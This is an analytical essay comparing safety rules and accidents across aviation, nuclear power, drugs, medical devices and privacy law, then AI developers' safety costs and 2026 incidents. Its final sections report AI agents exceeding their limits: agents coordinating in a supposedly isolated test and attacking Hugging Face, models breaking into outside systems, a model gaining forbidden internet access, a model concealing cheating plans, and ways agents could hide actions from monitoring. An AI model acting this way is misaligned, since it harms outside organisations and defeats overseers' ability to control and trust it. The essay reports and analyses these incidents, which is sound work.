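American airlines carried fewer than 10,000 passengers in 1926 and around 400,000 in 1930. Federal safety rules at least didn't prevent this growth, though they are unlikely to explain all of it. The Post Office was also paying airlines to carry mail, aircraft were improving, and Charles Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic in 1927 had made flying glamorous.

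Plane crashes continued, but they tended to end a particular design or manufacturer rather than aviation as a whole. In 1931 a Fokker airliner with wooden wings crashed in Kansas and killed Knute Rockne, a famous football coach. The government temporarily grounded the model, and airlines turned to the all-metal aircraft that Boeing and Douglas built over the next few years.

The British company de Havilland had the world's first jet airliner, the Comet, in service by 1952. Two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954, and the authorities grounded the rest. Engineers found that repeated changes in pressure had cracked the metal. De Havilland had tested for this, but on a cabin that earlier high-pressure tests had strengthened. An improved Comet entered service in October 1958, the same month as the larger Boeing 707, which took most of the market. A better test would have taken months. Without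 one, de Havilland lost more than four years and its lead, though jet travel as a whole was set back much less.

Boeing later made a comparable mistake with the 737 MAX, where a control system relied on a single sensor. Two crashes killed 346 people, and US regulators grounded the model from March 2019 to November 2020, but passengers kept flying in other aircraft.

The industry also learned from crashes how to make others less likely. In 1978 an airliner ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, after the crew failed to make the captain understand how little was left. Airlines responded by training crews to speak up and work together, according to the World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?*. Aviation staff can also report mistakes to a confidential database.

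The airship *Hindenburg* caught fire in 1937, killing 36 people, and passenger airships never recovered. Aeroplane accidents had killed many more people by then, but aeroplanes were faster, and airlines were about to start flying them across the Atlantic. An accident can more easily end a technology's use when customers have an alternative.

### Safety work or calmer voters?

If the trust argument is right, a technology should do well until a preventable accident and recover once people see that the fault is fixed. If overreaction causes the damage, restrictions should outlast the fault, do more harm than the accident, and vary more with a country's politics than with the danger.

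| Case | Trust argument | Overreaction |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Poor fit: the decline came first | Partial fit: rules raised costs that were already rising |
| Chernobyl | Partial fit: the firms that lost business could not have prevented it | Good fit in countries that gave up safer reactors |
| Gene therapy | Good fit, though other setbacks contributed | Poor fit: the viruses really were dangerous |
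| Uber and Cruise | Good fit for Cruise, poor fit for the industry | Poor fit: Waymo kept growing |
| Aviation | Good fit for particular aircraft | Poor fit |

Germany is the best example of overreaction. It closed about half of its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, although they had not become any more dangerous. Makarin and his colleagues cite an estimate that this cost three to eight billion euros a year, largely through air pollution as power stations burned more fossil fuel.

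However, overreaction strengthens a developer's reasons to invest in safety, because it makes *T* larger. If voters would shut a technology down for ten years when one year would be enough, the developer loses ten years, and preventing the accident is worth ten times as much. A developer also has much more control over its own tests than over public opinion.

Governments can also affect *T*. When an airliner crashes, independent investigators look for the cause, and regulators usually let the model fly again once its maker has fixed the problem. Because this procedure is already in place when a crash happens, politicians don't have to invent a response while people are frightened. Anyone who worries about overreaction to an AI accident has good reason to want similar investigators in place beforehand.

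In these cases the company at fault usually lost far more than the industry did. This partly supports Zuckerberg and Sacks, who argue that developers already have strong reasons to be careful. But Uber, Cruise and de Havilland had accidents even though they had those reasons too.

### Accidents that people forget

These cases are all famous, which makes them a poor sample. Someone who wants to show that accidents destroy technologies will naturally think of Three Mile Island and the *Hindenburg*, and few people cite accidents that changed little.

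Many technologies have stayed in use after serious accidents. Cars killed about 4,200 Americans in 1913 and more than 30,000 in 1930, while the number of cars on the road grew about twentyfold. The collapse of the Banqiao dam in 1975 killed tens of thousands of people in China, which later built the largest hydroelectric dam in the world. A gas leak at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in 1984, and farmers still use pesticides. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers and grounded thousands of flights, but most of the company's customers stayed.

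The sample is also biased in the other direction. It omits most cases in which caution saved an industry, because nobody writes histories of accidents that were prevented. A fair test would list every serious accident in many technologies and compare what happened to those technologies afterward with what happened to similar ones that had no serious accidents. Even for nuclear power, *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2016) found only a handful of statistical studies.

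Most of the technologies that survived their accidents had many users who depended on them and lacked a good substitute. General AI models already have hundreds of millions of users, so in this respect they are closer to cars than to reactors or airships. An accident therefore seems more likely to ruin one developer than to stop AI as a whole. It could still stop a particular use, such as agents that act without supervision, if lawmakers could ban that use without also banning chatbots.

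## What studies find when safety rules tighten or loosen

When an accident or a scandal leads to a new rule, economists can sometimes measure how much the rule reduces invention by comparing the companies it covers with similar ones it doesn't. Suppose companies under a new rule go from 10 inventions a year to 9, while comparable companies go from 10 to 12. The estimated loss is three inventions a year rather than one, because the regulated companies would probably have reached 12 without the rule. This method works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Studies using this or a similar method have found large losses from some rules and almost none from others.

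### New drugs after 1962

From 1938, American companies had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe. In 1962, after thalidomide, Congress also made them prove that it worked. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) found that this requirement markedly reduced innovation. According to Mulligan (2022), he estimated that it cut the number of new drugs from 41 a year to 16. Peltzman concluded that patients lost far more from good drugs that never reached them than they saved on useless ones, and compared the net loss to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

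The FDA and others replied that scientists were running out of easy discoveries. A shortage of easy discoveries would have affected other countries too, but the number of new drugs in the United States fell by 54% relative to Britain. Other countries were also tightening their rules, so the comparison may understate the effect of the American rules.

A count of new drugs doesn't separate useless drugs from cures, though, and Congress meant the law to keep useless ones off the market. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago recounts that critics challenged Peltzman to show how many of the missing drugs would have proved ineffective. An official review of drugs the FDA approved between 1938 and 1962 allows a rough estimate, since it judged about 30% of the products ineffective. If 30% of 41 new drugs a year would have been useless, a perfect law would have removed about 12.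 The actual law removed 25, so about half of the missing drugs might have worked. Some of those may have been near copies of drugs already on sale, so patients would hardly have missed them.

Mulligan argues in his analysis of the Covid-19 pandemic that delay has another downside, because people waiting for an approved treatment may turn to remedies outside the FDA's control, some of them harmful.

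It is also doubtful that the 1962 law would have prevented the disaster that inspired it. The Cato Institute (2024), which favours deregulation, quotes two drug researchers who think thalidomide would have passed the new tests. The FDA was still reviewing the drug under the old law when doctors discovered the birth defects, so an ordinary safety review, and some luck with its timing, kept thalidomide off the American market. Peltzman's figures are about the later requirement to prove that a drug works, so they don't show that the safety review was too expensive. Drug companies introduced many important medicines, including antibiotics, in the two decades after the safety review began.

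### Medical devices under lighter review

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes. Makers of Class III devices, which carry the most risk, usually need clinical evidence before they can sell a product. Makers of Class II devices typically have to show only that a product is much like one already on sale, and makers of Class I devices generally just register with the agency. In a survey of 204 companies, most of them young, the average cost of bringing a device through the FDA was $75 million for Class III and $24 million for Class II.

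*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compares types of medical device that the FDA moved to a less strictly regulated class with similar types it didn't move. After the FDA moved 12 types, including some soft contact lenses, from Class III to Class II, inventors and companies filed 140–315% more patents and applications for new devices. Other inventors also cited the new patents more often, which suggests the extra inventions weren't trivial. Companies with the least FDA experience increased their applications by about 850%, compared with 50% for the most experienced.

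Some of these percentages are large because the starting numbers were small. The number of companies submitting their first device rose by 600%, but it started at 0.1 a year for each device type, so the increase was roughly from one company a decade to seven. Fiedler, in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, gives absolute figures from an earlier version of the study. Each device type gained about 15 patents a year, on top of an initial 8 a year, as well as 2.3 new devices a year.

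Safety didn't clearly change after these moves, though Rogers's preferred comparison suggests hospitalisations may have risen. With only 12 device types, he could easily have missed a real increase in harm.

The results were quite different when the FDA moved lower-risk devices, such as ventilator tubing, from Class II to Class I. Inventors filed perhaps 62% more patents, although this isn't statistically significant in Rogers's preferred comparison. Outpatient procedures that used the devices became 32% cheaper, or about 13% cheaper when professional medical coders, instead of an AI model, matched the devices to the procedures. Serious injuries became less common, with hospitalisations falling by 61–71%.

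Rogers thinks devices became safer because their makers became more exposed to lawsuits. While a device was in Class II, its maker could often defend itself in court by pointing to the FDA's clearance. When the device moved to Class I, the maker lost that defence. Two other results support this explanation. Safety improved more at large companies, which can't easily escape a lawsuit through bankruptcy. And in 2015 the FDA deregulated another group of devices, but their makers had already lost the defence, and safety did not improve.

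This is the best evidence so far for the view of Zuckerberg and Sacks that liability can replace regulation. It comes from products with well-understood faults, whose victims could usually identify the manufacturer. Rogers suggests requiring small companies to carry liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect their safety measures. A similar requirement could help with moderate AI accidents, but no insurer could pay for the largest ones.

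Rogers also found that the effect on safety depends on a device's age. He estimates that moving a device type from Class III to Class II stops making it less safe about 30 years after its introduction, while for a move from Class II to Class I the figure is 63 years. These estimates are rough because they are the points where a fitted straight line crosses zero. The pattern is plausible, though, because engineers and regulators take time to discover how a product fails. General AI models are much younger than either threshold and change every few months, so the results for ventilator tubing don't show that developers could safely test these models less.

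### The first device of its kind

In Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), companies that brought a new kind of device to the FDA spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than their imitators. By a rough calculation, the delay adds at least 7% to the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. Small companies are less likely to go first, probably because they find it harder to pay for the wait.

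Stern found that the novelty of the technology explained little of the delay. Companies seem to have lost more time because they didn't know what Stern calls the "content and format" of a good application. Once the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device, approval times fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*. The guidelines saved almost as much time as a pioneer loses, without changing how safe a device had to be.

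Demanding tests can also help a good product. Grennan and Town's *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (2015) compared the United States with the European Union, which required less testing of medical devices before sale. It found signs that the stricter American tests gave doctors and patients valuable information. For coronary stents, the small tubes that hold an artery open, this information reduced uncertainty about quality and encouraged adoption. This supports the argument that testing helps new products by building trust, since getting a stent to market a year earlier does patients little good if doctors hesitate to use it.

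### Apps after Europe's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It restricted what companies could do with personal data and required them to protect it, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever was larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47%.

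The missing apps included many that users would have valued, because app developers are bad at predicting which of their products will succeed. The number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*. The total number of new apps fell only slightly more, so the missing ones would have succeeded nearly as often as the rest. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run the law reduces the value users get from the app market, beyond what they pay, by 32%.

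A survey of 650 German app developers makes these results more believable. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had finished an app and decided not to launch it. More than a third complained that they didn't know the details of the law, and one developer removed several small apps partly because the legal position was unclear.

Still, it is hard to be sure how much of the decline the law caused. It applied to any app with European users, wherever its developer was based, so there was no good comparison group of unaffected apps. The number of new apps also fell in Apple's store, which rules out a cause specific to Google but not a slowdown in the whole industry. The decline began in the second half of 2017, before the law took effect. Developers may have been preparing for it, or the app boom may have been ending anyway.

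The 32% figure also leaves out the value of the extra privacy. Apps asked for less sensitive information after the law, although they had already been moving that way. Someone who thinks the extra privacy is worth more than a third of what apps provide could accept all the results and still support the law.

### Laboratories after a death

In December 2008 Sheri Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles, was using a syringe to draw up a liquid that ignites in air. She wasn't wearing a lab coat. The syringe came apart, her sweater caught fire, and she died 18 days later. The University of California system then introduced more inspections, more training and stricter procedures for dangerous chemicals.

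Many scientists expected the new rules to reduce how much they published. *Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity* (Galasso, Luo and Zhu, 2023) tested this by comparing 512 of the university's "wet" chemistry labs, where people handle chemicals, with 80 "dry" labs, where they use computers and theory and the rules changed little. After 2008, the wet labs published about 3% fewer papers than the comparison predicted, or 0.28 fewer per lab each year, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

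This doesn't prove that the rules didn't reduce output. If the 3% drop is real, the wet labs together lost about 140 papers a year. Earlier studies estimated much larger losses from other setbacks, with output falling 15% when a lab unexpectedly loses equipment and 20% when a scientist loses a highly productive and helpful co-author. Output seemed to dip slightly between 2012 and 2015 and then recover, perhaps because the labs had got used to the rules and the safety office had made them easier to follow. The university also paid for protective clothing centrally, so a count of papers misses some of the cost.

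Labs that had relied most on dangerous compounds began to use fewer flammable compounds and fewer unfamiliar ones. Their general research topics didn't appear to change. A safety officer would probably welcome the change in compounds, but unfamiliar ones sometimes lead to discoveries.

The accident also cost the university more than $24.5 million, according to Buntz (2026) in *The price of a lab accident*. Ordinary precautions can prevent deaths like Sangji's.

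Studies of other workplaces have found mixed results. Galasso and colleagues cite a study in which mines became 11% less productive when they tightened safety after a disaster, and an experiment in which stricter government inspections had no significant effect on companies' productivity. The type of work may partly explain the difference, since working more slowly for safety reduces a mine's output, while chemists can still do tasks such as writing papers during an inspection.

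### Rules that change what people invent

A rule can also increase innovation that makes products safer. In late 2009 Americans learned that CT scanners had given some patients far too much radiation, including more than 200 people at one Los Angeles hospital who received about eight times the intended dose. Galasso and Luo, in separate work, compared scanners that use radiation with other diagnostic devices and found that after the news, companies patented more ways to reduce the dose and brought more new products to market. Manufacturers were responding mainly to worried customers, so this is better evidence for the technical argument than for regulation.

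The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a clearer test of a rule's effect. Its members agreed to cut production of CFCs, the ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. The economist Eugenie Dugoua compared patents and scientific papers on possible substitutes with those on other hazardous chemicals, and found a large increase in work on substitutes after the agreement. The chemical company DuPont had mostly given up looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when new rules seemed unlikely. Companies had little reason to develop a more expensive chemical until they knew their customers would have to stop buying CFCs.

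Economists call the general idea the Porter hypothesis, after Michael Porter. He and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that strict but well-designed environmental rules can trigger innovation. In the weak version of the hypothesis, a rule leads companies to invent more ways of complying. In the strong version, those inventions save or earn more than the rule costs. A factory that spends $10 million to meet a pollution limit and discovers a process that saves it $4 million fits only the weak version. It would fit the strong version too if the process saved $12 million.

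One objection to the strong version is that a company would look for a $12 million saving without being forced to. Some would, but managers overlook things, and a company may avoid an expensive search if its rivals don't have to make one. In 2018 Mark Cohen and Adeline Tubb combined 103 studies of environmental rules and competitiveness. The most common result was no clear effect. Positive effects were more common for whole regions and countries than for individual companies and factories. That could be because regional studies include the businesses that sell pollution equipment as well as those that have to buy it.

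Most of this work therefore supports the weak version better than the strong one. Even if the weak version is true, total innovation may not increase. The researchers who developed new sweeteners after the saccharin scare, for example, might otherwise have invented something else.

The threat of lawsuits can also encourage invention. Galasso and colleagues report that greater liability has, on average, led companies to spend more on research and patent more. But in one case, when suppliers' liability suddenly increased, innovation fell among the companies that depended on them. Something similar could happen in AI if cloud companies or publishers of open models refused to serve start-ups for fear of being sued over what the start-ups built.

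### Why the results differ

| Study | What changed | Compared with | Innovation | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peltzman | Companies had to prove that drugs work | Market trend, Britain | New drugs down from 41 to 16 a year | Fewer useless drugs |
| Rogers | Devices moved from Class III to II | Similar devices | Patents and applications up 140–315% | No clear change |
| Rogers | Devices moved from Class II to I | Similar devices | Patents up about 62%, uncertain | Hospitalisations down 61–71% |
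| Stern | A device was the first of its kind | Later devices of the same kind | 7.2 months longer in review | – |
| Janßen and colleagues | EU privacy law | Earlier quarters | New apps down 47% | Less intrusive apps |
| Galasso and colleagues | Stricter laboratory safety | Dry labs | Papers down 3%, not significant | Fewer flammable chemicals in the riskiest labs |
| Galasso and Luo | Publicity about CT overdoses | Other diagnostic devices | More patents and products | More ways to reduce the dose |
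| Dugoua | Montreal Protocol | Other hazardous chemicals | More work on substitutes | Alternatives to CFCs |

Part of the difference comes from whether people need permission. Requiring approval before sale delays harmless products as long as dangerous ones. The chemists in California had to work more carefully, but they didn't need approval for each paper. Under the Montreal Protocol, companies had to stop making certain chemicals but were free to find their own alternatives.

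But the EU's privacy law didn't require approval either, and it had one of the largest effects in the table. Fixed costs explain that effect better. If it costs €2,000 to check that an app is legal, every app expected to earn less than that will disappear, however careful its developer. The California labs had help with these costs because the university paid for some of the equipment and simplified the paperwork. The companies with the least experience gained most when the FDA relaxed its requirements, which also suggests that fixed costs burden newcomers most.

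Clear rules also matter. Uncertainty about what the FDA wanted delayed pioneers, and many German developers didn't know enough about the privacy law's details. A government can make its rules clearer without weakening them, so this is probably the improvement with the fewest drawbacks.

### What AI laws cost

These findings suggest that AI laws will differ widely in cost. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes several American laws. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act will take effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028. Connecticut's narrower law covers whistleblowers and companies' internal risk reporting.

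The California duties that Tam describes don't require developers to wait for permission, so the results for drugs and devices are a poor guide to the effects of these duties. The law's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it also largely avoids the problem of small apps. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of revenue for the smallest of these companies. A fine of that size gives a developer little reason to leave California, although paying it might sometimes be cheaper than complying.

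The audits in Illinois should cost more, because a company has to pay outsiders and give them access to its systems. How much more depends on what the auditors have to check. If they mainly read documents, both the cost and the benefit will be small. All four state laws are too new for anyone to have measured their long-term effects on innovation.

Companies that only use AI will bear some of the costs. Tam advises them to review their contracts with developers, restrict what AI systems are permitted to do, and make sure they can switch off autonomous functions. His firm sells this kind of advice, so it has an interest in presenting the laws as demanding. Some of these costs may not be due to the laws, since a sensible company might take some of the same steps anyway after the accidents of 2026.

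The EU's AI Act is more demanding, and published estimates of its cost differ greatly. When the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000–7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000 and that verification would add €3,000–7,500, for a total of 5–9% of the system's value. The Commission had an interest in a low figure. The Center for Data Innovation is affiliated with ITIF, which has long opposed precautionary rules for AI. It put the law's total cost at €31 billion over five years and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%.

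Researchers who had worked on the Commission's cost study objected that the Center had misused their figures. They had estimated that the rules could add up to 17% to the cost of a high-risk system if its maker had not already done any of the required work. The Center applied this maximum to AI in general, though the researchers expected only 5–15% of systems to count as high-risk. If the share is 10%, a cost of €31 billion falls to about €3 billion, and it would be lower still if some companies already keep records and test their systems.

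Both estimates date from before legislators added duties for general-purpose models, so they are of little use for estimating what the Act costs a frontier developer. They are also averages. The Commission's study estimated that setting up a new quality management system costs between €193,000 and €330,000. A large manufacturer may already have such a system, while a start-up with one product might have to pay the full amount.

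It is too early to measure the Act's full effect on European start-ups. The EU has postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems, so a fall in investment now could reflect only investors' expectations of those duties. Expectations can matter, as the decline in new apps before the privacy law took effect suggests. But Europe attracted far less AI investment than the United States before anyone proposed the Act, so the gap does not measure how much investment the Act has deterred.

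In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub fell by around half over the next two working days and then recovered. More Italians also began using tools that hide their location online. The ban therefore had a small effect, partly because it was easy to evade. Programmers depend on AI much more now, so the same ban would probably be more disruptive.

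Better evidence on the effects of tighter safety rules may come slowly, as it has for medical devices in Europe. The EU's stricter device regulation took full effect in 2021. Until 2026, according to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, the claim that the resulting delays reduce innovation rested largely on companies' own reports. One of that year's new studies uses an economic model in which longer assessments use up part of a device's patent term. It predicts that three more years of protection for Class III devices would increase development for the European market by about 13%. The direction of the effect is reasonable, but a model's prediction can't show how many devices the rules have actually prevented.

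The AI Act's regulatory sandboxes could reduce uncertainty. Eguiluz and colleagues describe how a company in a sandbox develops and tests a system under official supervision before selling it. The company gets advice on what the law requires and faces no fines as long as it follows the agreed plan. Stern's results suggest that such advice could save a lot of time, especially if officials publish what they learn so that later applicants don't have to ask the same questions.

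### Why a prevented catastrophe rarely appears in the data

These studies measure costs better than they measure the prevention of rare disasters. Suppose an industry has a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe that would cost 2,000, and a rule that costs 10 a year removes the risk completely. On average the rule prevents losses of 20 a year, twice what it costs. But over any ten years, there is a 90% chance that no catastrophe would have happened even without the rule. An economist studying such a period would record a cost of 100 and no benefit, and might reasonably report that the rule had failed.

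A larger sample helps with ordinary injuries. Rogers could detect a change in hospitalisations because doctors and manufacturers report many of them, and because a faulty device doesn't harm patients who use a different one. A catastrophe that affected everyone would leave no unaffected group for comparison, and if it caused extinction, nobody would be left to do the study.

The FDA usually moves a device to a lower class because it has a good safety record, so the results also can't show what would happen if the agency relaxed the rules for the most dangerous products. Similarly, evidence that a law slowed down the makers of phone apps doesn't show whether it is worth slowing down the developer of a model that can attack other companies' computers.

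Researchers can get around part of this problem by counting smaller failures. Aviation regulators can judge whether a procedure is safe without waiting for a crash, because pilots report near misses. California's incident reports could eventually allow the same for AI, if developers describe their failures consistently and people outside the companies can study them. Even then, a fall in minor incidents would suggest a lower risk of catastrophe only if the two had the same causes. A developer could stop its agents from breaking into websites and still miss a fault that could cause a catastrophe.

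## What safety work and safety failures have cost AI developers

AI developers had enough smaller failures in 2026 to roughly compare the costs of safety work with the costs of going without it. A more precise comparison isn't possible because companies publish their models' test scores but rarely what they spend on safety.

### The alignment tax

Researchers usually measure the alignment tax by testing the same model before and after safety training. If it solves 80 of 100 maths problems before and 76 after, the tax is four percentage points. The result depends on the test, since a model trained to refuse questions about nerve agents might score the same in maths but much lower in chemistry. The comparison also leaves out any extra computing power the developer needs each time someone uses the model, and any customers lost because the model refuses harmless requests.

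The best-known early measurement suggested that the benefits of alignment could outweigh the resources it requires. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. OpenAI hired people to write good answers and to rank the model's own answers. It trained a scoring model to predict their rankings, then adjusted InstructGPT to produce answers that scored highly. People preferred the answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

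The extra training for the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. That figure doesn't include what OpenAI paid the people who ranked the answers. The extra training lowered scores on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, but OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text.

But OpenAI was mostly teaching the model to do what customers asked. When researchers told InstructGPT to write something toxic, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did. InstructGPT is good evidence for the technical argument where customers notice the improvement, but it provides little evidence about work on dangers they never see.

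### Reasoning models

Newer models work through a problem at length before they answer, and safety training can damage this ability. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Tiansheng Huang and colleagues trained an open reasoning model with 32 billion weights to refuse harmful requests. Training on short, immediate refusals lowered the model's average accuracy on maths and science problems by about 31 percentage points. Training on refusals that included some reasoning lowered it by only about 7 points, but the model then gave harmful answers much more often than it did after training on the short refusals.

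Few customers would pay for a model that had lost 31 points. But other researchers soon found methods that reduced reasoning much less. *STAR-1* (2025) used only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and raised safety scores by 40% on average while lowering reasoning scores by 1.1%. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) limited how far training could change the model's weights, which produced a safe model with almost no loss of reasoning. Much of the original loss therefore came from a crude method, and a modest amount of safety research reduced it.

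All three studies used fairly small open models and mainly measured whether a model refuses bad requests. But in most of the failures of 2026, agents did things nobody had requested. Nobody has published a comparable before-and-after measurement of how much preventing such actions reduces a frontier model's capabilities.

In 2025 OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever its written reasoning contained a plan to cheat. The model often kept cheating but stopped writing the plan down, which made the cheating harder to detect. The researchers suggested that developers might have to avoid training the written reasoning directly and accept a smaller improvement in the model, which they called a "monitorability tax".

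### Guarding a finished model

A developer can also use separate filters to check users' requests and the model's answers. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that its filters, called constitutional classifiers, cut the success rate of attempts to get round a model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. The filters needed 23.7% more computing power and made the model refuse another 0.38% of ordinary requests. A version that Anthropic described in January 2026 needed only about 1% more computing power. A company that spends $1 billion a year on computing to answer its customers would pay about $10 million a year for the newer version, compared with $237 million for the earlier one.

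Benchmarks don't measure everything customers dislike. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) concedes that many users found the model's safeguards too broad. The company also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could study attempts to get around the safeguards, a policy that "carries real costs for us with customers". A law firm or hospital might reject Fable 5 because of the data policy alone, even if the model reasons well.

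### How much developers spend

No frontier developer is known to publish an audited figure for the share of its money or computing power that goes to safety. OpenAI came closest to a commitment in July 2023, when it promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. It dissolved the team ten months later, and people who knew the team's work told reporters that the team had never received close to that share.

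Safety papers are easier to count than safety spending. Yoshua Bengio and other researchers estimated in the journal *Science* in 2024 that 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. They wanted large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on it. But the share of papers is a poor guide to the share of spending, because a single training run can cost more than thousands of papers.

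Any percentage would also depend on what the developer counts as safety. The share could be large if it included all training on human feedback, but would be small if it included only work on catastrophic risks. Even a small share would be a lot of money. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's prospectus for investors, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. One percent of that is $8 billion, spread over several years, or 800 times the annual budget of the US government's testing centre.

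### Whether distrust holds customers back

Part of the commercial case for safety is that people adopt what they trust. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston points to aviation and to cybersecurity, a $300 billion industry that he thinks makes the internet economy possible. He gives no data on AI adoption, and he runs a fund that invests in AI safety companies. Part of that $300 billion is also a loss, since companies would need to buy less protection if their software had fewer flaws. Ralston doubts that markets alone will deal with the most serious dangers.

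Surveys show that AI use is widespread even though many people distrust it. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, but more distrusted the tools' accuracy (46%) than trusted it (33%). The same year, the University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that about two thirds used AI regularly, but fewer than half were willing to trust it.

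People can use a tool they distrust if they can check its work. A programmer can run AI-written code and see whether it does what she wanted. An agent that books travel or changes a company's records overnight is harder to check, so distrust probably limits how much people delegate to AI more than whether they use it at all.

Businesses have reason to be cautious about AI. In a 2025 McKinsey survey, about half of the respondents whose organisations used AI said it had caused at least one problem, most often inaccurate output. Those organisations had already adopted AI, whereas American businesses that hadn't most often told the Census Bureau that it didn't seem to apply to their work. The consulting firm Gartner predicted in 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value and poor risk controls. Of these reasons,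 only poor risk controls concern safety, and Gartner didn't say how many cancellations they would cause.

None of these surveys asks how much more AI a business would have bought if it had been safer. They also mix serious dangers with ordinary reliability problems, such as a chatbot inventing court cases.

### What Anthropic's sales can't show

People often cite Anthropic as evidence that safety work helps sales. Fortune made this case under the heading "Safety leads to sales", arguing that Anthropic's research on making models follow instructions, and on why models produce their answers, addresses problems that business customers also have.

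Anthropic's revenue has grown quickly. It was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, which Mowshowitz reports was 45% more than in the second. Those figures imply about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second.

But Anthropic also sells some of the most capable models available, especially for programming, and there is no otherwise identical company that spent less on safety to compare it with. Its sales might have grown as fast or faster if it had spent nothing on preventing catastrophes.

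Mowshowitz attributes the third-quarter slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several of Anthropic's models and partly to Fable 5's data retention, which is a safety measure. He also writes that Anthropic did badly that quarter compared with OpenAI, even though OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face near the start of it. The comparison suggests that a better model can outweigh a serious incident, at least for a while. It doesn't show that customers are indifferent to safety, because Anthropic disclosed failures of its own in the same quarter and business contracts can take longer than a quarter to change.

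Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that it could suffer from a serious incident at any frontier developer, which could lead to public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Companies list every risk they can think of in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic's list takes up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages.

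### Time lost in 2026

The clearest costs of the past year are interruptions.

| What stopped | Who decided | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Access to Claude Fable 5 | US Commerce Department | 12 June to 1 July |
| Full release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | 26 June to about 8 July |
| OpenAI's training of models for release | OpenAI | Two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned training run | OpenAI | Until 28 August |
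| Anthropic's outside tests of hacking ability and its riskier training | Anthropic | Several weeks for the training |
| Training of OpenAI's most capable models | OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October |
| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | No new date known |
| Main training run of Anthropic's next model | Anthropic | At least six weeks |

OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July. The evaluation group METR, which OpenAI allowed to investigate, found that some 1,200 agents had been communicating during a supposedly isolated test, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI didn't realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. In August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results, on models it was preparing for release. That pause lasted two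 weeks, and OpenAI held its largest planned run until 28 August.

Anthropic checked its records and disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests dating back to April. It disclosed a fourth incident in September. In response, the company halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking ability. This hurt safety as well as speed, because outsiders learn less about what a model can do while such tests are suspended.

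In September another of OpenAI's research models gained internet access that it wasn't supposed to have. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and most other work with its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to a company statement quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI didn't announce the restart until 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders could easily have thought that training was still on hold.

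During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its own research systems. They found previously unknown flaws, which the company then fixed. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites depend on, and a corrected version has since been released, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's work to contain its own models therefore made other companies' software safer too.

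OpenAI had still not shown that its systems were secure. On 22 October, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, reported that an earlier trial review had found several more weaknesses. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the groups had not checked this.

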